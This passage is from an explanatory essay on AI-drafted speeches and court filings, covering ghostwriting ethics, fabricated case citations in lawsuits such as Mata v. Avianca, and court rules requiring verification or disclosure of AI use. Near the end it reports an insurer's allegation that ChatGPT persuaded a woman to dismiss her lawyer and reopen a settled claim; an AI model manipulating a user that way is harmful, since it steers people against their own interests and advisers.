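This does not fully justify a duty to disclose, because the audience wants to know whether the speaker can defend the text, and disclosure only tells it that a tool was used. As *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* observes, marking content as generated by a model does not explain what part the model played in the judgment, and leaving the model out does not show that the researcher has taken on its reasons. Disclosure is at best a clue to whether the speaker can defend the text. Suppose, with invented numbers,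 that one speaker in ten cannot explain some claim in a speech she wrote herself, and that three in ten cannot when an AI system wrote the draft. A labelled speaker is then three times as likely to be unable to explain a claim, which makes the label worth having, although seven in ten labelled speakers have done nothing wrong. If three in ten also cannot explain a speech written by their party's office, the audience has just as much reason to want a label on that.

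### The ghostwriting objection

Politicians have long delivered other people's words without saying so, and few voters seem to mind. According to *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession* (Świątczak-Wasilewska, 2024), Alexander Hamilton drafted George Washington's Farewell Address, and nearly all US presidents have had similar help. Canadian MPs read out scripts from their leaders' offices and from civil servants. In all these cases the speaker adopts the words by delivering them, so opponents can quote them back at her and voters can punish her for them, whoever wrote the draft. If that accountability is enough when a speechwriter's role is undisclosed, it should also be enough when a chatbot's is.

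The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion, that both AI authorship and human ghostwriting should be disclosed. Ernest Bormann, an American scholar of speech, attacked ghostwriting in 1961 in *Ethics of Ghostwritten Speeches*, calling it deceitful and akin to plagiarism because the speaker takes credit for abilities that the speech does not really demonstrate. This complaint is separate from the accountability argument, and taking responsibility for the words does not answer it, because a candidate may stand by every word of a brilliant speech and still give voters a false idea of how well she thinks.

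Defenders of ghostwriting thought Bormann's picture of leadership old-fashioned. Matthew Seeger, writing about company executives in 1992, identified three assumptions behind the practice: executives are too busy to write, using a ghostwriter is much like using an accountant, and the audience more or less knows. The last matters most, because a speaker cannot deceive people about something they already know. But Świątczak-Wasilewska also reports the scholar Tarver's observation that closing by thanking the speechwriter would badly weaken most speeches, which should not happen if audiences really knew and did not mind.

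Świątczak-Wasilewska put Bormann's charge to 20 speechwriters, including some who wrote for the British, Dutch and Swedish prime ministers. Most rejected it, with some calling it "ridiculous" or "stupid". That is unsurprising, since they were defending their own trade and she found them through speechwriters' conferences. The conditions they attached are more useful. The Swedish prime minister's writer described "hours and hours of dialogue" beforehand, and another said that nobody should deliver a speech without entirely endorsing it. They saw an ethical problem when writer and speaker hardly work together, or when lobbyists supply the text. A backbencher who reads a script from the leader's office does not meet the condition of collaboration, and neither does anyone who reads out a chatbot's text without looking at it first. A member who spends an hour arguing with a chatbot over her draft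 might meet it.

The sociologist Erving Goffman's *Forms of Talk* (1981) divides "the speaker" into an animator, who makes the sounds, an author, who chose the words, and a principal, whose position the words express. In an ordinary ghostwritten speech, the politician is the animator and principal, and the writer is the author. On 2 June 2026 a Canadian MP told the House of Commons about photographing a motion and asking AI what it thought, then read out what was "literally the response" (openparliament.ca, 2026). The MP was the animator of those words but not their principal.

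Oliver's slips are a problem for the view that delivering a speech is enough to adopt what it says. He delivered the sentence about a more natural version as part of his speech, but nobody supposes he was asserting it. Listeners exempted that sentence because it was obviously a mistake, yet they hold him to the neighbouring ones, to which he may have given no more thought. A defender can reply that adoption is a convention about liability, like signing a contract without reading it, and that conventions always exempt obvious slips. This reply works for assigning blame, but it doesn't help a listener who wanted to hear Oliver's reasons.

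Philosophers who write about AI drafts mostly agree that the machine cannot be held accountable for them. In *Authorship and ChatGPT*, van Woudenberg (2024) and two co-authors argue that ChatGPT is not an author, because it cannot assert or promise anything and cannot take responsibility for its text. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) reports that others describe the output as "authorless works" or propose that the human and the system share authorship. *When disclosure rules are not enough* emphasises authorial warrant, its term for a human contributor's ability to understand, justify and defend a particular claim, which it says a model lacks. The claim about the model is open to dispute, since current systems can produce a justification, often a good one, for almost anything they have written. But a chatbot has no seat in the chamber, so nobody there can question or penalise it, and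 only the speaker can answer for the text.

### What older rules demand

Institutions faced hidden or ready-made words long before chatbots, and their rules do not agree.

Parliaments have approached the issue through rules on reading speeches. Erskine May, the standard guide to procedure at Westminster, tells members not to read their speeches, though they may use notes. It reasons that debate depends on members responding to one another, which a series of set speeches does not allow. In Canada, Speaker René Beaudoin restated a similar rule in 1956, with generous exceptions for ministers and party leaders giving important policy speeches, new members, and anyone speaking in a second language or on a technical matter. Smith wants to return to that ruling, ban prepared speeches and change the speaking times that encourage members to fill 20 minutes.

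These rules restrict reading from a text, whoever wrote it, so a member may not read out her own essay but may memorise an aide's draft. Oliver would still have broken them, and they support accountability better than a label would, because people who speak from notes usually have to know their case. Their weakness is enforcement. Chairs have let reading speeches become normal, and enforcing the rules would also penalise nervous or disabled members who need the text.

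American lawyers sometimes draft filings for people who then represent themselves in court. In Formal Opinion 07-446 (2007), the American Bar Association's ethics committee decided that a lawyer may do this without telling the court, replacing an earlier opinion that had objected to extensive hidden help. The concern was that a hidden lawyer might give litigants an undeserved advantage, because judges read self-represented litigants' papers leniently. The committee answered that any help good enough to give an advantage will be obvious from the filing. Some courts disagreed. In *Duran v. Carris* (2001), a federal appeals court had already required lawyers who ghostwrite appeal briefs to sign them, and a signature carries the duties of Rule 11, the federal rule on what a signature certifies.

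The opinion supports people who see no need to disclose AI help, but its reasoning applies poorly to chatbots. It depends on judges being able to tell from a filing how good the help was. A chatbot can produce a professional-looking brief that relies on a nonexistent case, so a judge might drop the leniency without getting the reliability a lawyer would have brought.

The third American rule requires disclosure outright. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 29 governs friend-of-the-court briefs, which outsiders file to advise the judges. Unless the outsider is the federal government or a state, the brief must state whether a party's lawyer wrote any of it and whether a party paid towards it. The court can then see whether a party is using a seemingly independent brief to argue its own case again. The outsider's own lawyer may write the whole brief without disclosing it. The rule targets hidden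 interests, so it would not require disclosure of an AI system that drafts on the outsider's instructions. The closest AI equivalent would be a company giving residents a tool it built to write letters supporting its planning application.

Together, the older rules give little support to a general duty to name a text's drafter. They require disclosure when a hidden drafter has a stake that would change how the audience judges the text. The case for a stricter rule on AI drafting therefore depends on how it differs from human ghostwriting.

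### How an AI differs from a human ghostwriter

Cost is the plainest difference between a chatbot and a human ghostwriter. Literary Hub's *Ghost Writing* notes that language generators produce text more cheaply and quickly. Human speechwriters mostly serve people with budgets, so it counts in the chatbot's favour that it extends this help to town councillors and litigants without lawyers. But when a long speech took somebody a day's work, a member needed a reason to give it, and chatbots remove that limit. Mitton complained that the length of Oliver's speech kept the assembly from more important business, though members padded out debates long before chatbots existed. The lower cost explains why the problem has grown, but it does not by itself give an audience a reason to know how any particular speech was written.

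Loyalty is a weaker argument for human speechwriters over chatbots than speechwriters suggest. According to Świątczak-Wasilewska, their trade association's code of ethics commits them to telling the powerful the truth, and Pro Rhetoric's *A speechwriter is not a tool* (2022) describes the job as helping leaders "say what they should". Some would refuse a client altogether. One American business speechwriter said "I'd quit first" about a speech aimed at harming people, but the Dutch prime minister's writer had written against personal conviction "a million times". A chatbot doesn't risk a career by refusing, though it may decline some requests under its maker's policies. If drafting tools shift their users' opinions, as some claim, that would count heavily against chatbots. But when a leader's office writes a member's speech, it serves the leader, who may want the opposite of what the member's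 constituents want. A member who instructs a chatbot herself may end up with a speech closer to her own views.

The same goes for knowledge of the subject and the speaker. At its best, speechwriting involves long conversations in which the speaker works out what she thinks, and a good writer produces a speech that only she could give. Practice often falls short of this. Świątczak-Wasilewska cites research finding that White House speechwriters since Lyndon Johnson's presidency have often been too poorly informed about policy to write about it accurately, and a Canadian government speechwriter told her that the approval process often removes a speech's authenticity. A chatbot can now draw on more general information about energy regulation than most aides can, but it has no information about the flats above the shops unless someone puts it in the prompt. Without that information, it will invent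 plausible local details.

Responsibility is a clearer difference between the two. A ghostwriter can lose a job or a reputation, and typically signs a contractual warranty for the work, as Stuff's *If using ChatGPT is cheating, what about ghostwriting?* (2026) describes. The audience sees none of this, and the speaker is liable in either case. But a human ghostwriter does assure the audience that at least one person has understood every sentence. If the minister cannot explain a figure, someone in her office can, and can correct it the same day. With an AI draft that the speaker has not read, possibly nobody has understood it. This is the best reason for treating the two differently. It applies equally when a human ghostwriter has used a chatbot and passed the result on, which the speaker may not know. It is therefore a more direct argument for asking whether a person has checked the text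 than for asking whether AI wrote it.

A chatbot can also write for both sides at once. A speechwriter would not draft both the opposition's question and the minister's answer, and a law firm that did the equivalent would face a conflict of interest. Gillham found a couple of exchanges in New Brunswick in which one flagged statement directly answered another. This is weak evidence, because about 23% of the longer speeches there were flagged, so roughly one neighbouring pair in twenty would both be flagged if flags fell at random. Still, opponents are useful in a debate partly because they make different mistakes, and if both sides have asked the same system what a clause means, neither is likely to notice that it got the clause wrong. Labelling both speeches "AI-assisted" would not reveal this, so the speakers would have to name the system and say what they asked it.

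## False citations in court filings and the duty to check

Courts have more experience than any other deliberative body with unchecked AI drafts. A lawyer who wants a judge to follow an earlier decision has to cite it, and anyone else can use the citation to look it up.

A citation such as "201 F.3d 109" gives a volume, a series of law reports and a page. Language models have learned this format from many examples, and they can produce citations with believable parties, dates and quotations for cases that don't exist. Lawyers call these hallucinations. When the person filing the document doesn't check the case, the opponent or the judge looks it up and finds nothing, and the court orders the filer to produce the decision or explain where it came from. Often nobody asks whether AI wrote the text until then.

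Tools that search a legal database before they answer can still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research products, though newer versions are probably better.

### Mata v. Avianca

The problem became famous through a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca in a federal court in New York. When Avianca asked the judge to dismiss the claim, the passenger's lawyers, who had only a limited research subscription, used ChatGPT to find precedents. *AI Hallucination Cases*, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's running database of court decisions on AI-fabricated material, records that their filing cited at least six decisions that do not exist and included invented quotations. One lawyer did the research, and a colleague signed the brief without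 checking it.

Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases that the passenger's lawyers had cited, and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, demanded copies. The passenger's lawyers stood by the cases and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, based on their "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court".

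Castel therefore punished the lawyers for failing to check the citations and then misleading the court, not for using ChatGPT or for not mentioning it in the brief.

### Concealment and denial

Two American appeals courts have since said that lawyers who hid the source of an error might have received lighter sanctions had they been open about it. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that the sanction would probably have been lighter had she "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming". In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), lawyers asked the Ninth Circuit for permission to correct their brief but did not disclose that AI had caused the errors. The court fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It wrote that disclosure and an apology at that stage might have earned "lesser sanctions".

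The legal data company Vaquill (2026) describes *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case in which lawyers deleted fake cases from their filing but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. In December 2025 the judge called this a coverup. The penalties and legal fees reached $110,204.38, the largest sum for an American lawyer in Charlotin's database.

A lawyer can also disclose AI use promptly and still fail to fix the text. In a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a day after the other side complained, a lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without checking the citations. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the corrected version removed only the quotation marks from the invented quotations and left in the false descriptions of real cases.

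Being open about AI use does not guarantee a light penalty. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports that a Maryland lawyer who admitted using AI paid $1,000, and that the court also reported her to her state's disciplinary authorities. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the Sixth Circuit removed a criminal defendant's appointed lawyer from the case and denied the lawyer payment after he admitted drafting with AI, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). By contrast, the Seventh Circuit imposed no penalty for a brief that a dissenting judge thought contained "an astonishing number" of bad citations, as UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* relates. These cases differ in too many ways for their penalties to show the effect of concealment. The statements in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* are better evidence, because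 each court compared what a lawyer did with what the same lawyer could have done.

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the English High Court dealt with a barrister who had cited five nonexistent cases while acting for a homeless man against a London council. Her side played the errors down when the council's lawyers raised them. She denied using AI, but the judges did not believe her explanation and concluded that she had either included false citations deliberately or used an AI tool. They referred her to her regulator but decided against contempt of court proceedings. The same ruling covered a solicitor who had relied on his client's research, in which 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist.

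The judgment, quoted in Local Government Lawyer, describes a "professional duty" to check research done with AI against authoritative sources such as the official law reports. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Victoria Sharp, one of the judges, warned that lawyers who fail to check could be prosecuted.

People who represent themselves also file false citations, and they have less training to catch them. Rashonna Moore represented herself in an appeal over alleged discrimination by the Oklahoma city that employed her. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the Tenth Circuit said it could not find eleven of the cases she cited, and that two others did not support her points. The judges ordered her to provide copies or an explanation, and to identify any AI tools, prompts and outputs she had used. She replied 17 days late, neither admitted nor denied using AI, and blamed inconsistent citation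 formats. To support that explanation, she cited another nonexistent case at 201 F.3d 109, a page in the middle of an unrelated decision.

The appeals court dismissed the case as a sanction. This made little difference to Moore, because she had already lost. Her brief had not addressed the lower court's reason for rejecting her claims, which was that she had complained to the federal employment agency too late. In any future filing with the appeals court, she must also state under penalty of perjury whether she used generative AI, and verify that her cases exist. The judges added in a footnote that inventing the cases without AI "would be even worse, and our sanctions would remain the same".

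The Nebraska Supreme Court took the same approach in *State v. Smith* (December 2026), a criminal appeal. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), a lawyer admitted that two citations were fictitious, could not explain them, and said that nobody had used generative AI to write the section containing them. The court struck out the citations and the related arguments and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It never determined where the citations came from, because her duty to check them did not depend on that.

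### How many cases there are

Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve self-represented litigants, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The most precise split covers only the United States, where Vaquill counted 1,492 entries on 12 October. Of these, 885 (59%) involved self-represented litigants and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Most of the rest involved expert witnesses, prosecutors and judges.

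In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate collection. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had 100 confirmed or suspected entries in October. He provisionally attributed 64% to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers, and the rest were mixed or unclear.

These shares do not show that self-represented people are more careless than lawyers, because nobody knows how many filings each group drafts with AI. Charlotin generally includes a case only when a court discusses AI use in more than a passing remark and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material, though he also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the AI use. The database therefore excludes errors that nobody noticed and errors that never reached a written decision. It also excludes AI-written filings with correct citations, which may be most AI-written filings.

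Some of the entries record only warnings. Of the 587 American entries for lawyers, Vaquill found 116 with a professional sanction. For 466 of these 587 entries, the database gives the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified", so the court often inferred AI use from the type of error. That inference can be uncertain. For example, a commercial tracker listed the Nebraska case as an AI incident although the court had made no such finding.

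The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. The latest figures will probably rise, because decisions can take months to enter the database. Charlotin added 150 cases between 10 October and late November, more than the fourth-quarter figure, so some were probably older decisions.

Charlotin credits most of the fall to better AI models and thinks that hallucinations are not a major problem. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026), written for Maryland's bar association in July, calls them a "recurring systemic problem", citing a rise in American entries from 37 in 2024 to 524 in 2025. Neither view can be tested properly without the total number of AI-assisted filings. Nor does a fall in errors show how much AI drafting goes undisclosed.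 If lawyers drafted twice as many filings with AI and disclosed the same share, but each filing were a quarter as likely to contain a fake case, the number of fakes would halve while undisclosed drafting doubled.

### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to papers filed in civil cases in American federal trial courts. A lawyer, or a litigant without one, must sign each paper. By signing, they certify that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the paper has no improper purpose, its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. Judges can punish violations.

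Castel wrote in *Mata* that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", so a lawyer who cites one without looking it up breaks Rule 11. The duty falls on the lawyer who signs the filing, regardless of who drafted it. In one case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas held that all five lawyers who had signed filings with invented authorities broke the rule, although it released one from further sanctions.

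This is the basis for the argument that courts need no special rule on AI. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* points out that Castel punished the *Mata* lawyers under Rule 11, and that in 2023 Colorado suspended a lawyer over fictitious cases from ChatGPT without needing an AI rule. That lawyer had discovered the problem before a hearing, did not tell the court and blamed an intern. *Moore* also supports the argument. Rule 11 does not apply in appeals courts, but the Tenth Circuit still found that its inherent powers and a rule requiring briefs to cite supporting authority were enough to dismiss her appeal.

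These examples show that courts can punish false citations under existing rules, but not that the rules prevent them. American entries in the database multiplied after 2023, even though Rule 11 was in force throughout. But many more people were using AI by then, so the increase does not prove that a special AI rule would have worked better.

### From the Fifth Circuit to the Tenth

The Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed such a rule in November 2023. Filers would have checked one of two boxes, which Texas Lawbook reproduces, to certify either that nobody had used generative AI to draft the document or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy and approved it. Many lawyers objected that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, and the court dropped the proposal in June 2024, according to UNC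 Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026). The court later fined the lawyer in *Fletcher* without the rule.

By 2026 the same objection had less force. Connecticut's state judges adopted a rule in June, and the Tenth Circuit posted one on 20 November. Its clerk, Christopher Wolpert, had told Reuters that lawyers must already check their filings but the court kept seeing cases where they had not. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026) reports his explanation and notes that the court would be the first of the 13 federal appeals courts with a separate AI requirement.

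| Rule | What the filer must do | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit proposal, 2023, dropped 2024 | Certify either no generative AI, or human review and approval of all generated text, including citations and legal analysis | For a false certificate, the court may strike out the document and sanction the signer |
| Connecticut Practice Book § 4-9, June 2026 | Anyone who used generative AI must "independently verify all citations, legal authorities or evidence" it produced | Sanctions up to loss of the case, by nonsuit (for a plaintiff) or default judgment (for a defendant) |
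| Tenth Circuit, in force from January 2027 | Lawyers and self-represented parties must certify that a human verified all cited authorities and quotations | The court may treat the affected issue as waived, strike out the document, affirm the judgment or dismiss the appeal, impose a fine, or award the opponent legal fees |

Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, describes the Tenth Circuit's penalties, which include treating an issue as waived. The party then loses the point that the fake case was supposed to support, which seems more proportionate than a dismissal. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals also has waiver as a penalty in its own verification rule.

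A new certificate repeats an old duty, but it may still help self-represented people, who are less likely than lawyers to know what a signature commits them to. They learn more from a sentence about invented cases than from a general reference to existing law. It is doubtful that a certificate would make a hurried lawyer check, because the lawyer who signed the *Mata* brief had already certified it by doing so.

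When these rules apply depends on their wording. Connecticut's covers only material that generative AI produced. Mealey's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that a signature now certifies compliance and that the court has no obligation to check. The rule's list of AI tools includes Google Bard and Neeva, names no longer on the market when the judges adopted it, but it also covers "similar technology". If a Connecticut lawyer denied using AI, as the Nebraska lawyer did, a judge would have to establish AI use before applying this rule, or else rely on the general duties. Florida's new rule avoids this difficulty because, as UNC Law Library describes it, it requires verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited", regardless of who or what wrote the filing.

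A certificate can also disclose AI use indirectly. Checking the Fifth Circuit's second box would have shown the judges that the filer had used AI. The Tenth Circuit's September proposal required a certificate for documents prepared with AI, so filing one would also have disclosed its use. In June 2026, New York's state courts separated the two duties, requiring lawyers to verify their filings but not to disclose AI use, according to LexBlog (2026). Some judges require both verification and disclosure.

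### Harms that checking does not reach

A duty to check citations catches false ones whether they came from a chatbot, a trainee's mistake or a dishonest lawyer, even if the filer does not know that AI was involved. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior English prosecutor cited a nonexistent case, which the newspaper understood had come from an AI answer generated during an internet search. A prosecutor who thought of this as an ordinary search might honestly have ticked a box denying AI use, but looking the case up would have exposed the error. Checking citations does not, however, show the court who wrote the rest of the document.

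Hicks explains that a free online lookup shows only whether a case exists. Someone has to read the case to see whether it supports the point, and confirming that no later court has overturned it takes a further search. None of these checks reveals a weak argument. Hicks cites research on AI-written briefs in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A client could lose that way even if every citation was accurate.

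Checking citations does not guarantee that lawyers did their own work. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit first became suspicious because a file name included "CoCounsel Skill Results", after an AI product for lawyers. The judges thought the brief might not be the lawyer's "independent work", and only then found three problematic citations. If those citations had been accurate, a rule that only required verification would have given the judges no grounds to object, even though a defendant with an appointed lawyer is entitled to that lawyer's judgment, which the public pays for.

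AI can also do harm by encouraging people to litigate. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that an insurer has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT convinced a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled. If the allegation is true, the insurer would have had to pay to defend a settled claim even without any false citations.

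The clearest example of a harm that a citation check cannot catch comes from an English case of grievous bodily harm. Courts there hear victim personal statements, in which a victim or relative describes the effects of the crime. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), summarising the Guardian, reports that a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the victim's mother and asked for a statement that would achieve "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but condemned the method. The statement cited no cases, and even if an officer had checked every fact in it against the transcript, the judge would still have been unknowingly reading a chatbot's attempt to express a mother's grief.

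## Court rules that require lawyers and litigants to disclose AI use

The English judges could not have learned from a citation check that Copilot wrote the mother's statement. Some courts therefore ask filers directly whether AI wrote any part of a document. They disagree about who should have to answer, for which documents and in how much detail, and a few have stopped asking.

### Judge Wang's certificate

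Judge Nina Y. Wang of the federal trial court for Colorado requires an "AI Certification" in every filing from 1 December 2025, under her *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (Wang, 2025). A July 2025 order of the same court records that when she asked a defence lawyer in person whether generative AI had produced a motion, his answer began "Not initially" (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2025).

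Wang's order requires a certificate with every filing, even a one-page request for more time, so lawyers who did not use AI must say so. Most other disclosure rules bind only people who used AI, so an unlabelled brief may come from someone who did not use it or from someone who ignored the rule. Under Wang's order, a missing certificate is itself a breach, and a filer who wants to hide AI use has to sign a false statement. This is probably the order's best feature, because many people who would stay silent about using AI will not lie to a federal judge in writing.

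The order requires everyone who contributed to the drafting to sign. Rule 11 requires only one lawyer's signature, but under this order even a trainee who wrote two paragraphs must sign. The order is aimed at chatbots, but read literally, it would also expose lawyers who ghostwrite filings for people representing themselves, a practice that the American Bar Association allows.

The certificate must state whether anyone used generative AI "in preparing the filing". If AI drafted any of the language, even if someone edited it later, the signers must also certify that a human reviewed it for accuracy and that every citation refers to a real authority. The reviewer can be the filer "or another human", so a partner may rely on an assistant's check.

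Wang supplies two sample certificates, which do not quite match the text of the order. The one for people who did not use AI says only that they did not use it "to draft this filing". If a lawyer has ChatGPT summarise 300 pages of emails and then writes every sentence herself, she has used AI in preparing the filing, but most people would not say that it drafted anything. She could therefore honestly sign the sample without answering the question in the order.

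The sample for AI users names ChatGPT and includes a statement that the client knew about its use and consented. The order's operative sentences require neither detail, and Wang offers the samples "for illustrative purposes only", but a cautious lawyer will include both.

If a filing lacks the certificate, Wang may strike it without considering its contents, but the filer may add the certificate and resubmit it.

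### The challenge in Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition

In April 2026 a plaintiff named Hessert asked Wang to drop the requirement. He was suing a non-profit organisation and many of its board members and officers, apparently without a lawyer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* quotes her ruling. Hessert argued that the order compelled him to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and violated his rights to due process and equal protection. He also argued that Wang was legislating from the bench and that the order encroached on work product, the material that people prepare for a lawsuit and can normally keep from their opponents. Wang rejected all of this in one sentence: "These arguments are without merit."

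That sentence gives no reasons, but the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, points out that courts constantly compel statements in briefs. Lawyers must certify the word count and that they sent the document to the other side, and must disclose who funded a friend-of-the-court brief. The Supreme Court has also described a lawyer's free speech rights during a court proceeding as "extremely circumscribed". These points answer the First Amendment argument well, because the certificate is a factual statement about the filing and commits nobody to an opinion.

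The other arguments against this particular order also look weak. Due process mainly requires notice and a fair chance to be heard, and a litigant who can refile a corrected document has lost little. The equal protection argument faces the difficulty that every filer signs the certificate, whether or not they have a lawyer or used AI. Work product protection covers drafts, notes and a lawyer's thinking, whereas the certificate reveals that a tool was used and perhaps which one. Against the objection that the judge is legislating from the bench, Rule 83 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge regulate practice in any way consistent with federal law and the court's own rules. It also bars penalties for breaking a requirement found only in a judge's order unless the person had actual notice of it in that case.

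The decision settles very little beyond Hessert's own case. Wang was judging an order she had written, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even on the same court. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such orders, lists a separate one by another Colorado judge, Kathryn Starnella. Nobody has yet asked an appeals court whether "preparing" is too vague a term to justify punishment, whether a judge could throw out a whole case for a missing certificate, or whether a rule may require disclosure of the prompts.

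### Other American orders

Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first order of this kind in 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). Starr required lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify at the start of a case either that no generative AI would draft any part of their filings or that a human would check whatever it drafted. Hundreds of state and federal judges have since issued or amended orders on AI. Many of these orders deal with accuracy or confidentiality and do not require disclosure.

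Judges who require disclosure ask for different things. In *Disclosure and Certification Requirements*, Palk, chief judge of the Western District of Oklahoma, requires the name of the tool. A rule that now applies across Starr's whole district, the Northern District of Texas, requires a heading on the first page (Yeary, 2026). A 2025 order by Judge José Arteaga of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania goes furthest and requires filers to identify the passages AI generated (quoted in full in the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*). In May 2026 the courts of Miami-Dade County issued their own certificate in the Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants*.

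| Order or rule | Who must make a statement | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Wang, Colorado | Everyone, in every filing | Use or non-use of AI; if AI drafted anything, that a human reviewed it and the authorities are real |
| Northern District of Texas, Local Civil Rule 7.2(f) | Anyone who used generative AI to prepare a brief | The fact, on the first page; the specific parts, if the judge asks |
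| Chief Judge Palk, Western District of Oklahoma | Anyone who used generative AI to prepare any document | The fact, the specific tool, and that the filer checked the AI-drafted parts |
| Judge Arteaga, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | Anyone who used generative AI to prepare a paper in his cases | The fact, the exact portions, the tool and how the filer used it, and that every citation is accurate |
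| Miami-Dade Administrative Order 26-15 | Anyone whose filing contains content that generative AI drafted or generated | The fact, that the filer verified the citations and AI-drafted language, and that the filer accepts full responsibility |

Of the five rules, only Miami-Dade's has a certificate that makes the filer both disclose the AI's part and expressly adopt the result. The filer "accepts full responsibility for the contents of this submission", and so could not use the disclosure to disown the words, as Mette Frederiksen did with hers. The rule exempts routine research on legal AI platforms, as well as spelling, grammar and clarity edits if the filer drafted and verified the substance. It is the most carefully designed of the five, but it contains errors. It directs readers to the wrong paragraph for the certificate and warns AI users to guard against "the use of appropriate language",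 presumably meaning "inappropriate".

Neighbouring Broward County issued a matching order in the same week. WLRN's *Broward, Miami Dade courts issue order transparency on AI usage* (2026) quotes its chief judge, Carol-Lisa Phillips, on "the importance of consistency and uniformity". Nine days after the Miami-Dade order, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) called the local orders "reasonable and motivated by valid concerns" but said that they had produced a patchwork of obligations. It barred the state's courts from imposing disclosure or certification requirements about AI, whether through orders, policies or a judge's own practices. The ban took effect on 15 June, so Miami-Dade's certification requirement lasted 27 days. Florida's courts may still warn people about AI, but they now rely on the signer's statement that the cited authorities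 exist.

Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, withdrew his AI order after almost a year because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. Other courts require disclosure only from litigants who have already caused problems. In *Laud Essandoh v. Capital One Bank NA* (2026), a plaintiff admitted at a hearing in April that generative AI had put inaccuracies into his part of a joint report, and the court then issued a disclosure and certification order. The Tenth Circuit issued a similar order against Rashonna Moore. Such orders don't burden careful filers, but courts issue them only after somebody has noticed a mistake.

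No nationwide federal rule requires disclosure of AI drafting, and amending the federal rules usually takes two to three years. The AI proposal that the federal judiciary released for comment in August 2025, a new Rule of Evidence 707, would instead apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. A party who wanted to show the jury a program's estimate of a car's speed would have to meet that test, but the rule would not cover briefs written by a chatbot.

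### New York's bill and New York's guide

New York's Assembly Bill 8546 would add a disclosure requirement to the state's civil procedure law. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, anyone filing a document drafted with the help of generative AI would have to attach an affidavit, a sworn statement, disclosing the use and certifying that a human had reviewed the source material and verified the AI's content. Appeal briefs would need the same disclosure. Filers who had not used AI would not need to submit an affidavit.

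New York's state courts took a different approach. In January 2026, their AI advisory committee argued that the best protection against false citations was the certification "implicit in the act of signing the paper", rather than a ban or a disclosure requirement (Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026)). The courts adopted a rule along these lines, Part 161, in March. It took effect on 1 June and covers civil and criminal cases in all the state's courts (Pospis Law's *New York Courts' New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026)).

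On 26 October the same committee issued a guide for lawyers on the risks of preparing court papers with AI. 何 (2026) reports in *紐約州法院祭AI指引 律師提交文件須防「幻覺」* that the committee tells lawyers to verify every fact, quotation and claim independently, check AI text for hidden bias, and keep a written record of the checks. Lawyers do not have to disclose AI use, according to the Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026).

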